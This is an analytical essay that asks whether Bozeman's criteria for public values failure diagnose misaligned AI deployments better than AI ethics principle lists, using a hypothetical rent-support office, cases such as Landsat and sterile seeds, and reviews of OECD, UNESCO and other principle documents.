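# Diagnosing misaligned AI deployments with the criteria for public values failure

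## What public values are, and what it means for a deployment to conflict with them

Public values failure, a concept from public administration, occurs when neither the market nor the public sector provides what a society's core public values require. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman proposed it in 2002 as a companion to market failure, the economist's term for a market that produces an inefficient result. He included a short set of criteria for identifying it in a policy or programme, such as benefit hoarding, in which a few people capture benefits that should reach everyone.

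Governments and companies now use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide who gets a benefit, whose insurance claim succeeds and what people read. When the software does harm, critics usually judge it against a list of ethical principles and call it unfair, opaque or unaccountable. Bozeman's criteria for public values failure are a less familiar alternative, which he devised for government programmes without software in mind. Whether they diagnose such harm better depends first on what public values are.

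### Public values and their neighbours

Bozeman (2007), quoted in Rutgers's *As Good as It Gets?* (2015), defines a society's public values as those that provide "normative consensus" about (a) which rights, benefits and privileges citizens should have, and which they should not; (b) what citizens owe each other, their state and their society; and (c) which principles should guide governments and their policies.

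Normative consensus means broad agreement on how things ought to be. For example, a hypothetical benefits office pays rent support to poor households. Under (a), only households that meet the conditions are entitled to the money. Under (b), claimants must report their income honestly. Under (c), the office must give reasons before it stops a payment. If the society it serves broadly agrees on all this, these are public values there. They may not be public values in another country, because public values vary across cultures and over time, according to Bozeman and Sarewitz (2005) in *Public values and public failure in US science policy*. Bryson, Crosby and Bloomberg (2015), in *Public Value and Public Administration*, say that analysts look for this agreement in constitutions, statutes, policies and opinion polls, and that it is rarely complete.

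Public values are principles, which makes them different from public goods. Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use does not diminish it; Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, gives clean air as an example. Rent support meets neither condition, because the office can refuse it and money that goes to one household cannot go to another, yet the principle that eligible households receive it may well be a public value. Few people think the state owes its citizens a fireworks display, even though one meets both conditions for a public good.

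On Rutgers's account, a value becomes public when people put it forward as part of the general interest. If everyone prizes a television and a nice couch, to use Rutgers's example, these are still private values, even though they are widely shared. Opinions about policy also change faster than the values behind them. *What Do We Want From AI?*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by John P. Nelson, who has written a book with Bozeman, makes this point about new technologies, where views may change quickly as people learn more. A majority might support a crackdown on benefit fraud and regret it months later, while believing throughout that eligible tenants should get their rent money. A poll can therefore be evidence of a public value if its questions cover the value itself and not just current policy.

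The public interest is harder to separate from public values. Bozeman uses the phrase for the outcomes that best serve a society's long-run survival and wellbeing. He considers it an ideal, whereas public values have "specific, identifiable content". Rutgers doubts that the distinction is so clear, arguing that any account of public values ends up relying on some idea of the common good, and that whether people agree on a value is a further question that the definition should perhaps leave out. Rutgers may be right as a matter of philosophy, but Bozeman's version is more practical for diagnosis because an analyst can find out what a society has committed itself to but cannot look up its long-run good. The drawback is that a society can agree on something unjust, such as excluding a minority from rent support, and an analyst using a standard based on agreement would then find no conflict.

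Finally, "public value" in the singular usually belongs to a different school. Mark Moore, of Harvard's Kennedy School, developed it as advice to public managers. In *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, Moore (2018) recalls an assignment to develop ideas of public management that were closer to those in business. A manager using his "strategic triangle" looks for a course of action that creates something valuable, has legitimacy and political support, and is one the organisation can carry out. Bozeman and Johnson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, point out that this approach starts with no fixed idea of government's responsibilities. Moore (2014), in *Public Value Accounting*, makes a democratic public the judge of what counts as valuable. The director of the rent-support office could use Moore's triangle to work out what to achieve with the available staff and budget.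 Bozeman's definition would be more useful to a tenant's lawyer, who wants to know whether the tenant received what the society had promised, and misalignment concerns that same question.

### Market failure and its counterpart

Economists say a market fails when prices or competition do not lead to an efficient outcome. One example is second-hand smoke, which CORE Econ's *Air pollution* mentions. A man who smokes at a bus stop pays for his cigarettes but not for the discomfort of the people next to him, who cannot sue him for it. He therefore smokes more than he would if he had to compensate them. Economists call this effect on bystanders an externality. A tax on cigarettes or a ban on smoking at bus stops may improve the outcome. Markets can also fail because of monopoly, distorted information or the cost of negotiating an agreement.

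Bozeman modelled public values failure on this idea but changed the test. In Bozeman and Sarewitz's version, the analyst asks whether there is still a failure to provide an essential public value even if the market is efficient. (They call this "public failure"; other sources call it "public value failure".) Their example is AIDS drugs. Public money paid for early research that the market would not have supported, and companies then developed effective and profitable medicines, but in 2005 the vast majority of people with HIV worldwide still could not get them. In market terms, this is a success. Efficiency and public value are separate scales, and a programme can do well or badly on either.

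The definition also mentions the public sector, so a deployment can be misaligned without producing a public values failure. Suppose the office wrongly stops a tenant's rent money and a tribunal restores it within days, before the landlord notices. The office's conduct conflicted with a public value, but the public sector as a whole still supplied what the value required. Criteria for the failure may therefore miss misalignment that another institution corrects in time.

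### Three levels of misalignment in one office

Value misalignment is a conflict between what a system or deployment actually pursues and the values it ought to serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative part, which values to encode. That division starts from the machine, but a deployment also includes the organisation, rules, incentives and people that put the machine to use, and the conflict can enter through any of them. The rent-support office can go wrong at the level of the model, the deployment or the institution.

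The office wants to find claims that it has overpaid, and it trains a model to do so. Nobody has a full record of true overpayments, so the developers use past recoveries, the cases in which the office demanded money back and got it. But people also repay because they are frightened or cannot face an appeal, so the model becomes very good at picking out claimants who will repay when asked. Recoveries are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true overpayments, and the model optimises the proxy. Gabriel's example of the same fault is an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. Predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will occur, is a closer parallel. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes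 that such software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime, so it sends officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most.

The model-level fault can also be harder to detect. Even with the right training target, a model may learn a rule that matches the target on old claims but departs from it on new ones. LaCroix treats this kind of fault as a problem of information, because the people in charge cannot see enough of the system's workings to know what it has learned.

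Suppose the office now has a better model, which accurately estimates the chance that each payment is wrong, and that is all its specification requires. The office connects it to the payment system, which immediately stops any claim that scores 30 per cent or above and gives the claimant fourteen days to prove the claim is sound. Among households that score exactly 30 per cent, seven in ten were receiving the right amount, but they lose their rent money anyway. The model's estimate for these households was correct, so retraining it would not help. The fault lies in the threshold, the automatic stop and the burden of proof. This is misalignment at the level of the deployment, because the model works as specified but is used for the wrong end.

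Suppose, finally, that the finance ministry has told the office to cut spending by a tenth, regardless of how many households qualify, and that the director's promotion depends on it. The automatic stop then does what the office wants, and the first model, which found people who give in without a fight, would do it better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states that an AI system can match its operator's intentions perfectly and still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with those of other institutions and people. Its example is social media, where a user's wish for connection turns into an engagement measure, then into a count of daily active users, then into quarterly revenue.

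A rough way to tell the levels apart is to ask which repair would last. If retraining the model ends the harm, the fault was in the model. If the harm continues until someone rewrites the threshold and the appeal rules, the fault was in the deployment. If management restores the old rules after an audit, the fault was in the institution. Real cases rarely fit just one level. In predictive policing, as LaCroix describes it, skewed data distort the objective, the distorted objective produces more skewed data, and the residents affected have the least power to correct the problem.

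LaCroix concludes that a system may be well aligned for one party and badly aligned for another, so talk of alignment has to specify for whom. In the rent-support office, the director and the tenant would give opposite verdicts on the same software. Public values offer a way to resolve this disagreement because they set the standard by what society has agreed it owes the tenant, regardless of what the director or the tenant wants. This is the main reason to think that a theory of public administration could help here. It applies to deployments and institutions, but it doesn't help in finding out what a model has learned.

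### Decisions by software that does not learn

An automated decision system is software that makes, replaces or steers official decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. Gabriel describes machine learning as methods that let a model learn from experience or data without explicit instructions. Many automated decision systems follow only explicit instructions, including some with the best-documented failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised debts against people who had received welfare payments, using income averages that a clerk could calculate by hand.

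Such a case is relevant to AI because how a score was produced makes little difference at the level of the deployment or the institution. A tenant whose rent money stops because of a bad score is in the same position whether the score came from a neural network or a spreadsheet, and the threshold, the burden of proof and the savings target would all stay the same if the software changed. The offices that buy AI also tend to be the ones that ran the older systems, with the same budgets and the same duties to claimants. Simple rules even have an advantage as evidence, because investigators can read them, which leaves less doubt about what the software did and who chose it.

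But the inference from rules to AI has gaps. A fixed rule can contain a bad proxy but cannot acquire an aim that nobody wrote down, so these cases provide no evidence about failures that arise in training. LaCroix proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, enter more settings and affect more kinds of people. This is a claim about structure, not a theorem, but if it is even roughly right, a single-purpose debt calculator is a poor guide to a general-purpose assistant. The famous cases are also an odd sample, because they are the ones that courts, journalists and official inquiries took up. That selection probably favours public agencies, which keep paper trails, over private firms, and sudden disasters over slow harms. Success on such cases would show that a tool can recognise institutional misalignment after the fact, in places that keep records.

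### What it means to diagnose

The question is whether the criteria for public values failure diagnose misaligned AI deployments better than lists of principles do. Diagnosing a deployment means using the evidence to determine whether it conflicts with public values and, if so, what the conflict is. A diagnostic tool must be able to clear a deployment as well as find a conflict, and people who apply it separately to the same evidence should mostly agree. A good diagnosis helps answer why the conflict arose and how to repair it, but does not settle either question.

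One of the two tools is the set of criteria, each describing a condition that an analyst can look for in a case. Bozeman and Sarewitz present their criteria in a table titled "a general diagnostic model", but they caution that the theory is a framework for deliberation, not a decision-making tool like cost–benefit analysis. The other tool is the principle list, a document that names general requirements for AI such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability.

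The Issues in Science and Technology essay argues that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but disagrees vehemently about what is fair in practice. That is true, but the essay does not extend the point to the public values Nelson and Bozeman themselves propose, which include civil liberties, the rule of law and public health. People can disagree about what the rule of law requires of a benefits office just as they do about fairness, so replacing one list of values with another gains very little. Any advantage the criteria have must come from how they describe failure.

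Even if the criteria were clearly better for diagnosis, they would not be better for every purpose. A ministry drafting conditions for software it has not yet bought has no harm to examine, so it may get more from a list of principles. An ombudsman with four hundred complaints about stopped rent money, by contrast, needs to know whether they amount to one failure or several. An engineer who suspects that the model learned the wrong rule from old claims can probably skip both tools and test the model.

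## The criteria for public values failure and how a diagnosis is made

Bozeman's original set, from 2002, has seven criteria for public values failure. According to Bozeman and Sarewitz, they partly mirror the causes of market failure, but they concern what people receive and how a society decides on it, whereas an economist would examine prices.

### The seven criteria

*Mechanisms for articulating and aggregating values* have broken down when political processes and social cohesion are too weak to communicate public values and combine them into collective choices. Bozeman and Sarewitz give the example of American research funding. In 1997 the National Science Foundation, under pressure from Congress, told the scientists who review its grant applications to consider social benefit as well as scientific merit. The National Academy of Public Administration evaluated the change and reported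 in 2001 that it was unlikely to do much good, partly because some reviewers opposed it. Bozeman and Sarewitz think the more basic problem is that scientists, though good judges of technical quality, were neither elected nor trained to judge what research is worth to society, and that the public has almost no way to express a preference between, say, breast cancer research and astronomy.

An *imperfect monopoly* exists when private parties may provide something that the public interest reserves for government. The failure is that government doesn't protect its monopoly, unlike the private monopolies that worry economists. Foreign policy is a simple example, because a private citizen who negotiates with another state can damage everyone's interests. Bozeman and Sarewitz also apply the criterion to clinical trials, where the US government leaves much of the protection of patients to research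 institutions. In 1999 an eighteen-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. His consent forms had misstated the dose and omitted the deaths of animals that received similar treatments, and both the doctor in charge and his university had a financial stake in the company that would have made the therapy. The criterion fits this case only loosely, because the government had supervised too little but no private company had taken over its job.

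*Benefit hoarding* occurs when individuals or groups capture public commodities and services, limiting their distribution to the population. Public money paid for much of the research behind the internet and many medical technologies, so Bozeman and Sarewitz suspect hoarding if only some people benefit from them. In a 2020 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* about who gains from public research, Bozeman gives the example of the artificial retina, which can prevent blindness but costs more than $100,000 an eye, and so does little for people without good insurance. High prices and patchy insurance can produce the same distribution without the greed that the word "hoarding" suggests.

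*Scarcity of providers* means that a society recognises a public value and agrees on public provision, but goes without because no provider is available. The United States came close to this with Landsat, a series of satellites that collect images of the Earth's surface. A 1984 law privatised the sale of the images, although studies had indicated the business could not yet support itself. The programme spent the next five years in financial crisis, high prices kept scientists from using the data, and by the early 1990s two ageing satellites had no planned successors. Congress intervened in 1992 to keep the programme going and restore access. The problem was easy to see because the market had failed too.

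A later shortage was less obvious. By the 1990s many companies sold geographic data, but in incompatible formats. A town that wanted to protect its wetlands could buy separate data on groundwater, pipelines and land use, but nobody provided them in a form it could combine. The companies did good business, yet the public value went unserved until the government began to set common standards.

A *short time horizon* counts as a failure when people act on a near-term view but a longer one shows that their actions work against a public value. American spending on energy research, public and private, fell by almost two-thirds in real terms from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. Oil was cheap, supplies were steady, and future generations could not influence the price, so the market gave little reason to spend more, even as evidence accumulated that fossil fuels were changing the climate. Bozeman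 and Sarewitz point out that government had taken the longer view before, when it required lead-free petrol although petrol prices did not reflect lead's harm to health.

The criterion of *substitutability against conservation of resources* covers policies that treat something as replaceable, or offer money for its loss, when no satisfactory substitute exists. Some American environmental rules let developers fill in a wetland if they build an artificial one elsewhere. The total area stays the same, but artificial wetlands tend to support fewer species.

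Bozeman and Sarewitz also apply this criterion to the sale of human organs. They quote an economist who asks why anyone should stop a dying patient from buying a kidney from a healthy person, since both come out better off. They answer that such sales degrade people, victimise the poor and always take place under economic or political duress. That is a serious objection, but most of it concerns the seller's circumstances rather than whether money can replace a kidney. The case of someone who sells a kidney to feed a family seems to belong under the remaining criterion.

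*Threats to subsistence* arise when market transactions endanger people's means of staying alive. For example, grain merchants might ship food out of a starving district because buyers elsewhere pay more. Every sale is voluntary and the grain goes to the highest bidder, so an economist may find no market failure.

### How the list changed

Bozeman and Sarewitz used only six criteria when they applied the framework to science policy in 2005. They left out subsistence, which is odd because the same article names a right to subsistence among America's core public values. Bozeman's *The Social Implications of Public Science Policy*, an undated set of slides that cites his 2007 book on public values, lists eight criteria. It restores subsistence, now combined with human dignity, and adds imperfect public information, which covers cases in which citizens have too little information to make informed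 judgements.

Bozeman and Johnson proposed two more criteria in 2015. The first is the public sphere, which they define as open communication and deliberation about public values and about collective action that bears on them. They distinguish this value from the institutions that support it, such as a physical or online meeting place. The public sphere overlaps with the mechanisms for articulating values, but one can fail without the other. If a town's residents debate a new road freely and the council ignores them, the public sphere is working but the mechanism for turning values into decisions has failed.

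Their other addition, progressive opportunity, is the social conditions that give people an equal ability to use their talents and reach their goals. It doesn't require equal results, because talents and experience differ, but it usually requires some remedy for inequalities with deep historical roots. For example, a free public library may be of little use to adults whom the state never taught to read. The original criteria would probably miss this problem because nobody is hoarding the books.

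Other researchers have used only the criteria that suited their cases. Anderson and Taggart (2016), in *Organizations, Policies, and the Roots of Public Value Failure*, used four of them to study for-profit colleges.

| Version | Criteria | Difference from the 2002 list |
|---|---|---|
| Bozeman's original, 2002 | Seven | None |
| Bozeman and Sarewitz, 2005 | Six | Omits threats to subsistence |
| Bozeman's slides, undated, citing the 2007 book | Eight | Adds imperfect public information; extends subsistence to human dignity |
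| Bozeman and Johnson, 2015 | The original list plus two | Adds the public sphere and progressive opportunity |
| Anderson and Taggart, 2016 | Four, for one case | Uses imperfect public information with distribution of benefits, scarcity of providers and short time horizons |

Some of the wording also changed, which can alter a diagnosis. In the 2002 list, the threat to subsistence comes from market transactions. In the slides, people should be treated with dignity and nothing should threaten their subsistence, whoever is responsible. If a government office cuts off a family's food ration by mistake, the case counts as a failure under the slides' wording but not under the 2002 wording. An analyst therefore has to specify which version they are using.

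Bozeman and Sarewitz call their list of criteria a starting point for discussion and do not claim that it is canonical. They add that an analyst can benefit from the framework without considering every criterion. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but critics could also call the underlying idea vague.

### The public-failure grid

Any of these failures can occur in a market that works well or in one that works badly. Bozeman therefore plots cases on what he calls a public-failure grid. One axis runs from market failure to market success and the other from public values failure to public values success. Examples from Bozeman and Sarewitz fill all four corners:

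| | Market failure | Market success |
|---|---|---|
| **Public values success** | The early internet, which linked scientists before anyone could profit from it | The commercial internet, as it looked in 2005 |
| **Public values failure** | Landsat after privatisation | AIDS drugs |

AIDS drugs started in the bottom left corner, because companies would not pay for the basic research and patients had no effective treatment. Public research money and the profitable drugs that followed moved the case to the right, but not up, because most people with HIV still went without the drugs. An official who thought only in terms of market failure would have considered the problem solved at this point, since the government's intervention had succeeded. Lower prices for poor countries, or a fund to buy the drugs for them, could have moved the case up without making the market any more efficient.

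The example also exposes a difficulty in the definition of public values. Bozeman and Sarewitz define them as what a society aspires to provide to all its citizens, but most of the people who went without AIDS drugs were not citizens of the countries that had funded the research. To call this a public values failure, an analyst has to show either that those countries had accepted an obligation to foreigners or that the relevant society is the whole world. Many people would accept one of these claims, but neither comes from the grid.

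The axes don't have units either. Bozeman and Sarewitz concede that readers might quibble with a policy's exact position, but they consider the exercise useful even if the positions are wrong. Positions can also change over time, so a diagnosis on the grid needs a date. Bozeman's slides place tobacco sales on the grid twice, once for 1950 and once for 2007, presumably because people had learned about the harms of smoking in between.

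### Public value mapping, with sterile seeds as the case

An analyst needs evidence to place a case on the grid with confidence, and public value mapping is Bozeman's method for gathering it. *Public Value Mapping*, a project description from the Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, assumes that researchers can identify public values, including those that economics captures badly. They can then judge an innovation by whether it achieves those values as well as by its contribution to growth. Each case study opens with a statement of the values at stake, so a critic can dispute them separately from the findings.

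Bozeman's slides divide the work into twelve steps. They suit research programmes best, and the case he has given most attention came out of one. On 3 March 1998 the US Patent Office granted a patent to the Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a company that bred cotton and soybeans. The patent covered a way to engineer seeds that grow into normal crops but do not produce fertile offspring. Farmers would have to buy new seed every year because they could not sow seed saved from the last harvest. Opponents named it terminator technology. Bozeman devotes a chapter of *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007) to mapping the case. The shorter account in Bozeman and Sarewitz does not go through the twelve steps, but its facts can illustrate them.

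In steps 1 to 4, the analyst sets the boundaries of the case, identifies the public values, sorts them into ends and means, and looks for ways to measure them, for example in mission statements and laws. The 1986 act that permitted such partnerships between government laboratories and companies mentions social well-being, but its stated reasons are almost all economic, such as productivity and the trade deficit, so the analyst would have to look elsewhere for the values that the critics defended. Food security is the obvious end. Farmers' freedom to save seed and the genetic diversity of crops are means to it. One possible measure is the share of poor farmers who can still obtain fertile seed.

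Steps 5 to 7 cover the researchers, the problem they want to solve, and the chain of causes that is supposed to lead from their work to a public value. The government and its partner wanted to stop farmers from reproducing seed without paying for it. The Department of Agriculture argued that companies would invest more in breeding if they could recover their costs, and that this investment would produce more nutritious and more resistant crops.

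The critics instead expected sterile seed to let companies take over the markets for wheat, rice and cotton, which they had largely neglected because they could not control what farmers did with saved seed. Large companies would drive out small ones, and local breeders would lose access to new varieties. A poor farmer who could not afford seed after a bad harvest would have nothing to sow.

In steps 8 to 10, the analyst turns the chain into hypotheses and tests them. Much depends on whether companies would develop varieties that poor farmers need and can afford. Bozeman and Sarewitz cite hybrid seed, which also loses some of its value when farmers replant it. Companies had generally not bred hybrids for the needs of poorer farmers. This supports the critics, although it concerns a different product.

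Steps 11 and 12 are the findings and the recommendations. Bozeman and Sarewitz diagnose benefit hoarding because public money had helped make it possible for a few corporations to gain control of seed selection and plant varieties, which farmers had managed for millennia. But the hoarding had not happened. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised under pressure from campaigners and foundations not to sell sterile seeds. The diagnosis is therefore a forecast, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about Landsat, a programme that people could watch deteriorate.

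The case also fits more than one criterion. Campaigners estimated that 1.4 billion people depended on seed saved from the harvest, which suggests a threat to subsistence, the criterion missing from the 2005 list. A loss of crop diversity might count as a false substitution. The choice of criterion affects the remedy. Cheap licences for local breeders might solve a hoarding problem, but they would not help a farmer who has no money for seed.

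Even a complete mapping would not determine whether to ban the seeds. The Department of Agriculture wanted to weigh the farmers' lost savings against higher yields and lower spending on fertiliser and pesticides. The criteria provide no weights or common unit for this comparison, which fits Bozeman and Sarewitz's caution that the framework is not a decision-making tool.

Bozeman had already tried the method on American cancer research. He found that the programmes' official reasoning linked laboratory, behavioural and population research to lower cancer rates but left out access to health care, without which a better treatment cannot help a patient. He also found that analysts have to invent much of a programme's causal logic because nobody has written it down. Two teams could therefore invent different versions and reach different findings. He called public value mapping "not yet a stable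 methodological construct".

### Failure drivers

A mapping can show that a public value has gone unserved without showing what caused the failure. Anderson and Taggart took up this question after critics complained that research on public values neglected the origins of failure. They use "failure drivers" to mean the attributes of public policies and organisations that help create a public values failure. They were interested in for-profit colleges because the colleges had attracted lawsuits, public anger and regulatory inquiries, but few people had asked how much of the blame belonged to the colleges and how much to the policies they operated under.

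Suppose a government pays colleges for every student who enrols, and one college pays its recruiters a bonus for each student they sign up. Students enrol without learning that few graduates find work in their field. The failure is imperfect public information. The payment rule is a policy driver, and the bonus is an organisational one. The two drivers reinforce each other. If a regulator banned the bonus, the college would still earn money from every enrolment and would probably find another way to push recruiters. If the government paid for completed degrees instead, the college would have less reason to offer the bonus. Anderson and Taggart set out to study this kind of interaction.

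A failure can be hard to tell from its driver because some of Bozeman's criteria describe causes. Benefit hoarding and threats to subsistence concern what happens to people, but a short time horizon is a way of making decisions. In the energy case, it helps explain why the climate will be worse for people born later. Under the definition, a short-term view is a failure only if it actually runs counter to a public value, so an annual budget doesn't count as a failure just because it covers a single year.

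In the rent-support office, the finance ministry's savings target and its link to the director's promotion are both drivers. The failure is that eligible households lose their rent money and no other institution restores it. An inquiry that reported only the lost payments might get the tenants their money back but leave the target in place for the following year.

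## AI ethics principle lists as diagnostic tools

An official reviewing the rent-support office's software would probably turn to a list of ethical principles, and there are many to choose from. For *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents with principles or guidelines for AI, from governments, companies, charities and universities. Almost two-thirds came out between 2017 and 2019. The researchers suspect this was partly a response to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of people's data, without their consent, to target political advertising.

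### What the lists contain

In the best-known review, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles, including non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good).

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the ideas grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, non-discrimination, access, redress |
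| Non-maleficence | 60 | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | Well-being, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

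None of the eleven principles appears in every document, but each of the first five appears in more than half. Social security, which the tenants depend on, falls under solidarity, and only six documents mention anything in that group. An assessor using a typical list could ask many questions about how the office reaches its decisions, but could only classify the loss of the rent money as general harm.

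Corrêa and colleagues found seventeen principles in their larger collection of documents. The five most common are close to those of Jobin and colleagues, but now include a group covering reliability, safety and security, which appears in 78 per cent of the documents. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found a similar group in 80 per cent of the documents they reviewed.

The number of principles depends heavily on how finely a reviewer sorts them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates earlier reviews, including one that found 47 principles in six documents and condensed them to five, and another that reduced 22 principles to three. Both reviews kept justice or fairness, which suggests that the principles do overlap even if the totals mean little.

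However, this overlap is among a fairly narrow set of authors. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents in the 2019 review, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The 2023 collection has only one document from Africa, although Corrêa and colleagues think this partly reflects the languages they read and the format they searched for. Authors also differ in emphasis, with governments most often calling for transparency, corporations for reliability, and civil society groups for fairness.

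Two lists carry more political weight than the rest because governments adopted them jointly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, issued the first. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers last revised in May 2024, has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
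- fairness, privacy and respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the updated version. It is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects them to do their best to carry out.

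The headings are as broad as those in other lists, but the text beneath them is more specific. Under transparency, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Where feasible, they should get a plain account of the data and logic behind a decision, and anyone harmed by the decision should have the information they need to challenge it. Under accountability, organisations should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can analyse the outputs later. These records would be very useful to someone investigating a harm.

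The other joint list is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO adopted in November 2021. A UNESCO flyer lists four values: human rights and dignity, diversity and inclusiveness, a flourishing environment, and peaceful and just societies. It then lists a larger set of principles, starting with "proportionality and do no harm".

### One word, several tests

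Two people can endorse the same principle and still disagree about whether a deployment breaches it. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of fairness. An Internet Society paper relates fairness to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while a New Zealand list defines it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. The rent-support office clearly fails the New Zealand test when it stops payments to households that were receiving the right amount. It is harder to say whether the office fails the Internet Society's test, since what those households have lost is not quite opportunity.

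The lists differ even more on accountability. Most hold developers responsible for their projects, but some also hold users and even algorithms responsible. Holding an algorithm accountable for a tenant's arrears does not help the tenant.

The lists disagree about what transparency requires an organization to disclose. Jobin and colleagues found lists that call for disclosing source code, how data is used, a system's limitations, who is responsible, or the money invested. The office could satisfy one list by publishing its source code, even if no tenant understood why her payment had stopped.

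Lists also differ in which systems they cover. Only 111 of the 200 documents in the 2023 collection define the technology they are about. If an assessor takes AI to mean software that learns, the list does not cover a scheme such as Robodebt, however much harm it does. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. People could disagree about whether Robodebt's income averaging counts as inference.

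### From a principle to a verdict

To judge a deployment against a principle, somebody has to turn the principle into a requirement and the requirement into a question, look for evidence that would answer the question, and decide which answers count as failures.

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, show how the middle steps can work. They break each value into criteria, which an assessor puts as questions, and list the evidence that would show whether the system meets them. The evidence may be a number, such as the false positive rate, a working practice, or something users can see for themselves. Privacy, for example, includes data protection, for which they draw on the European Union's data protection law. An assessor can use the framework as a checklist for a finished system or as goals for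 one still being designed.

A more recent tool adds steps before and after the comparison with criteria. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment for people outside the team that builds and runs a system. The assessor starts with a chart of who is responsible for what, from the initial case for having the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews people in each role, including those the system affects, and examines data, models and test results. Finally, the assessor compares this evidence with a rubric of good practice at each stage and writes a report with recommendations.

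The researchers tried this process on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which makes the rent-support office a natural illustration. If the assessor started from the OECD's transparency principle, the steps might look like this:

| Step | In the rent-support office |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency |
| Requirement | People whom a decision harms have the information they need to challenge it |
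| Question | Can a tenant tell from the office's letter which fact it doubts and how to correct it? |
| Evidence | A sample of letters, appeal records, interviews with tenants and caseworkers |
| Verdict | Failure if the letters give only a risk score and the fourteen-day deadline |

The result depends greatly on the third row. If the assessor had asked only whether the office tells tenants that it uses software, the same letters might have passed. Both questions are reasonable ways to test for transparency, and the one-word principle gives no reason to prefer the harder one. The OECD's fuller text does, because it mentions people's ability to challenge a decision. This is a good reason to use the detailed lists instead of one-word principles.

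The office could also correct this failure and still do harm. With better letters, tenants would know exactly why their money had stopped, but the threshold would still stop it for many households that were receiving the right amount. To catch this harm, the assessor has to apply another principle, such as the OECD's on safety or on the rule of law and human rights. The OECD tells readers to consider its five principles as a whole, so a pass on transparency would not clear the office, but it provides no rule for combining a pass on one principle with a failure on another. The rubric that Kim and colleagues use rates how mature a system is, which suits an organisation that wants to improve but not a tenant's lawyer, who would want a plainer answer.

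The assessor's independence also matters. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation works through a system's likely effects, ideally before launch. According to Kim and colleagues, these assessments are mainly for internal use. In the rent-support office, that could put the director in charge of grading the software on which a promotion depends.

### The lists in use

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure compliance with the principles, but there is far less evidence that measuring it helps. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of computing research that proposes measures for the eleven principles in the 2019 list, found 257 relevant papers. But Yurrita and colleagues observed in 2022 that auditors mostly looked for bias in data and outputs, and neglected values that depend on context and are hard to quantify. One of these is contestability, the ability to dispute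 a decision, which is what the tenants need.

Kim and colleagues report that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems have never been tested for usability or effectiveness. Their own evidence comes from trials on the housing tool and on a private company's system for tagging business documents, and from interviews with six experts. They conclude that the process can find problems specific to each system. This is encouraging, but they designed the process and ran both trials themselves, and they acknowledge that larger and longer studies are necessary.

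The lists do not seem to have changed developers' behaviour much. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, cites research showing that developers had not yet put the principles into practice, although they did pay attention to some related matters such as documentation. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) still reported little evidence that the lists had contributed to meaningful changes in design. Researchers working on aligning AI models with human values tend to use even shorter lists. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers in that field for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that most never define values, and they note that many researchers default to ready-made sets such as "helpful, honest and harmless".

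This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the lists would prevent harm, but a less serious one for diagnosis, because an assessor can use a list even if the developers never read it.

Documentation is one area where researchers have used lists to check existing systems. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) gathered requirements from published guidelines and grouped them under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. It then marked each requirement as present in or absent from model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. This method gives clear answers about documentation but not about deployment, because an office that uses a model may ignore limits that the card describes accurately.

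Counting how many harms in AI incident databases involve a breach of fairness, privacy or some other principle should allow a broader test, but the main classification schemes are not set up for this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes that sort incidents by cause, such as a skewed dataset, or by the resulting harm, such as financial loss. Some of the harm categories come close to principles. The MIT AI Risk Repository's scheme has one for discrimination and toxicity and another for privacy and security, and a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has one for human-rights violations.

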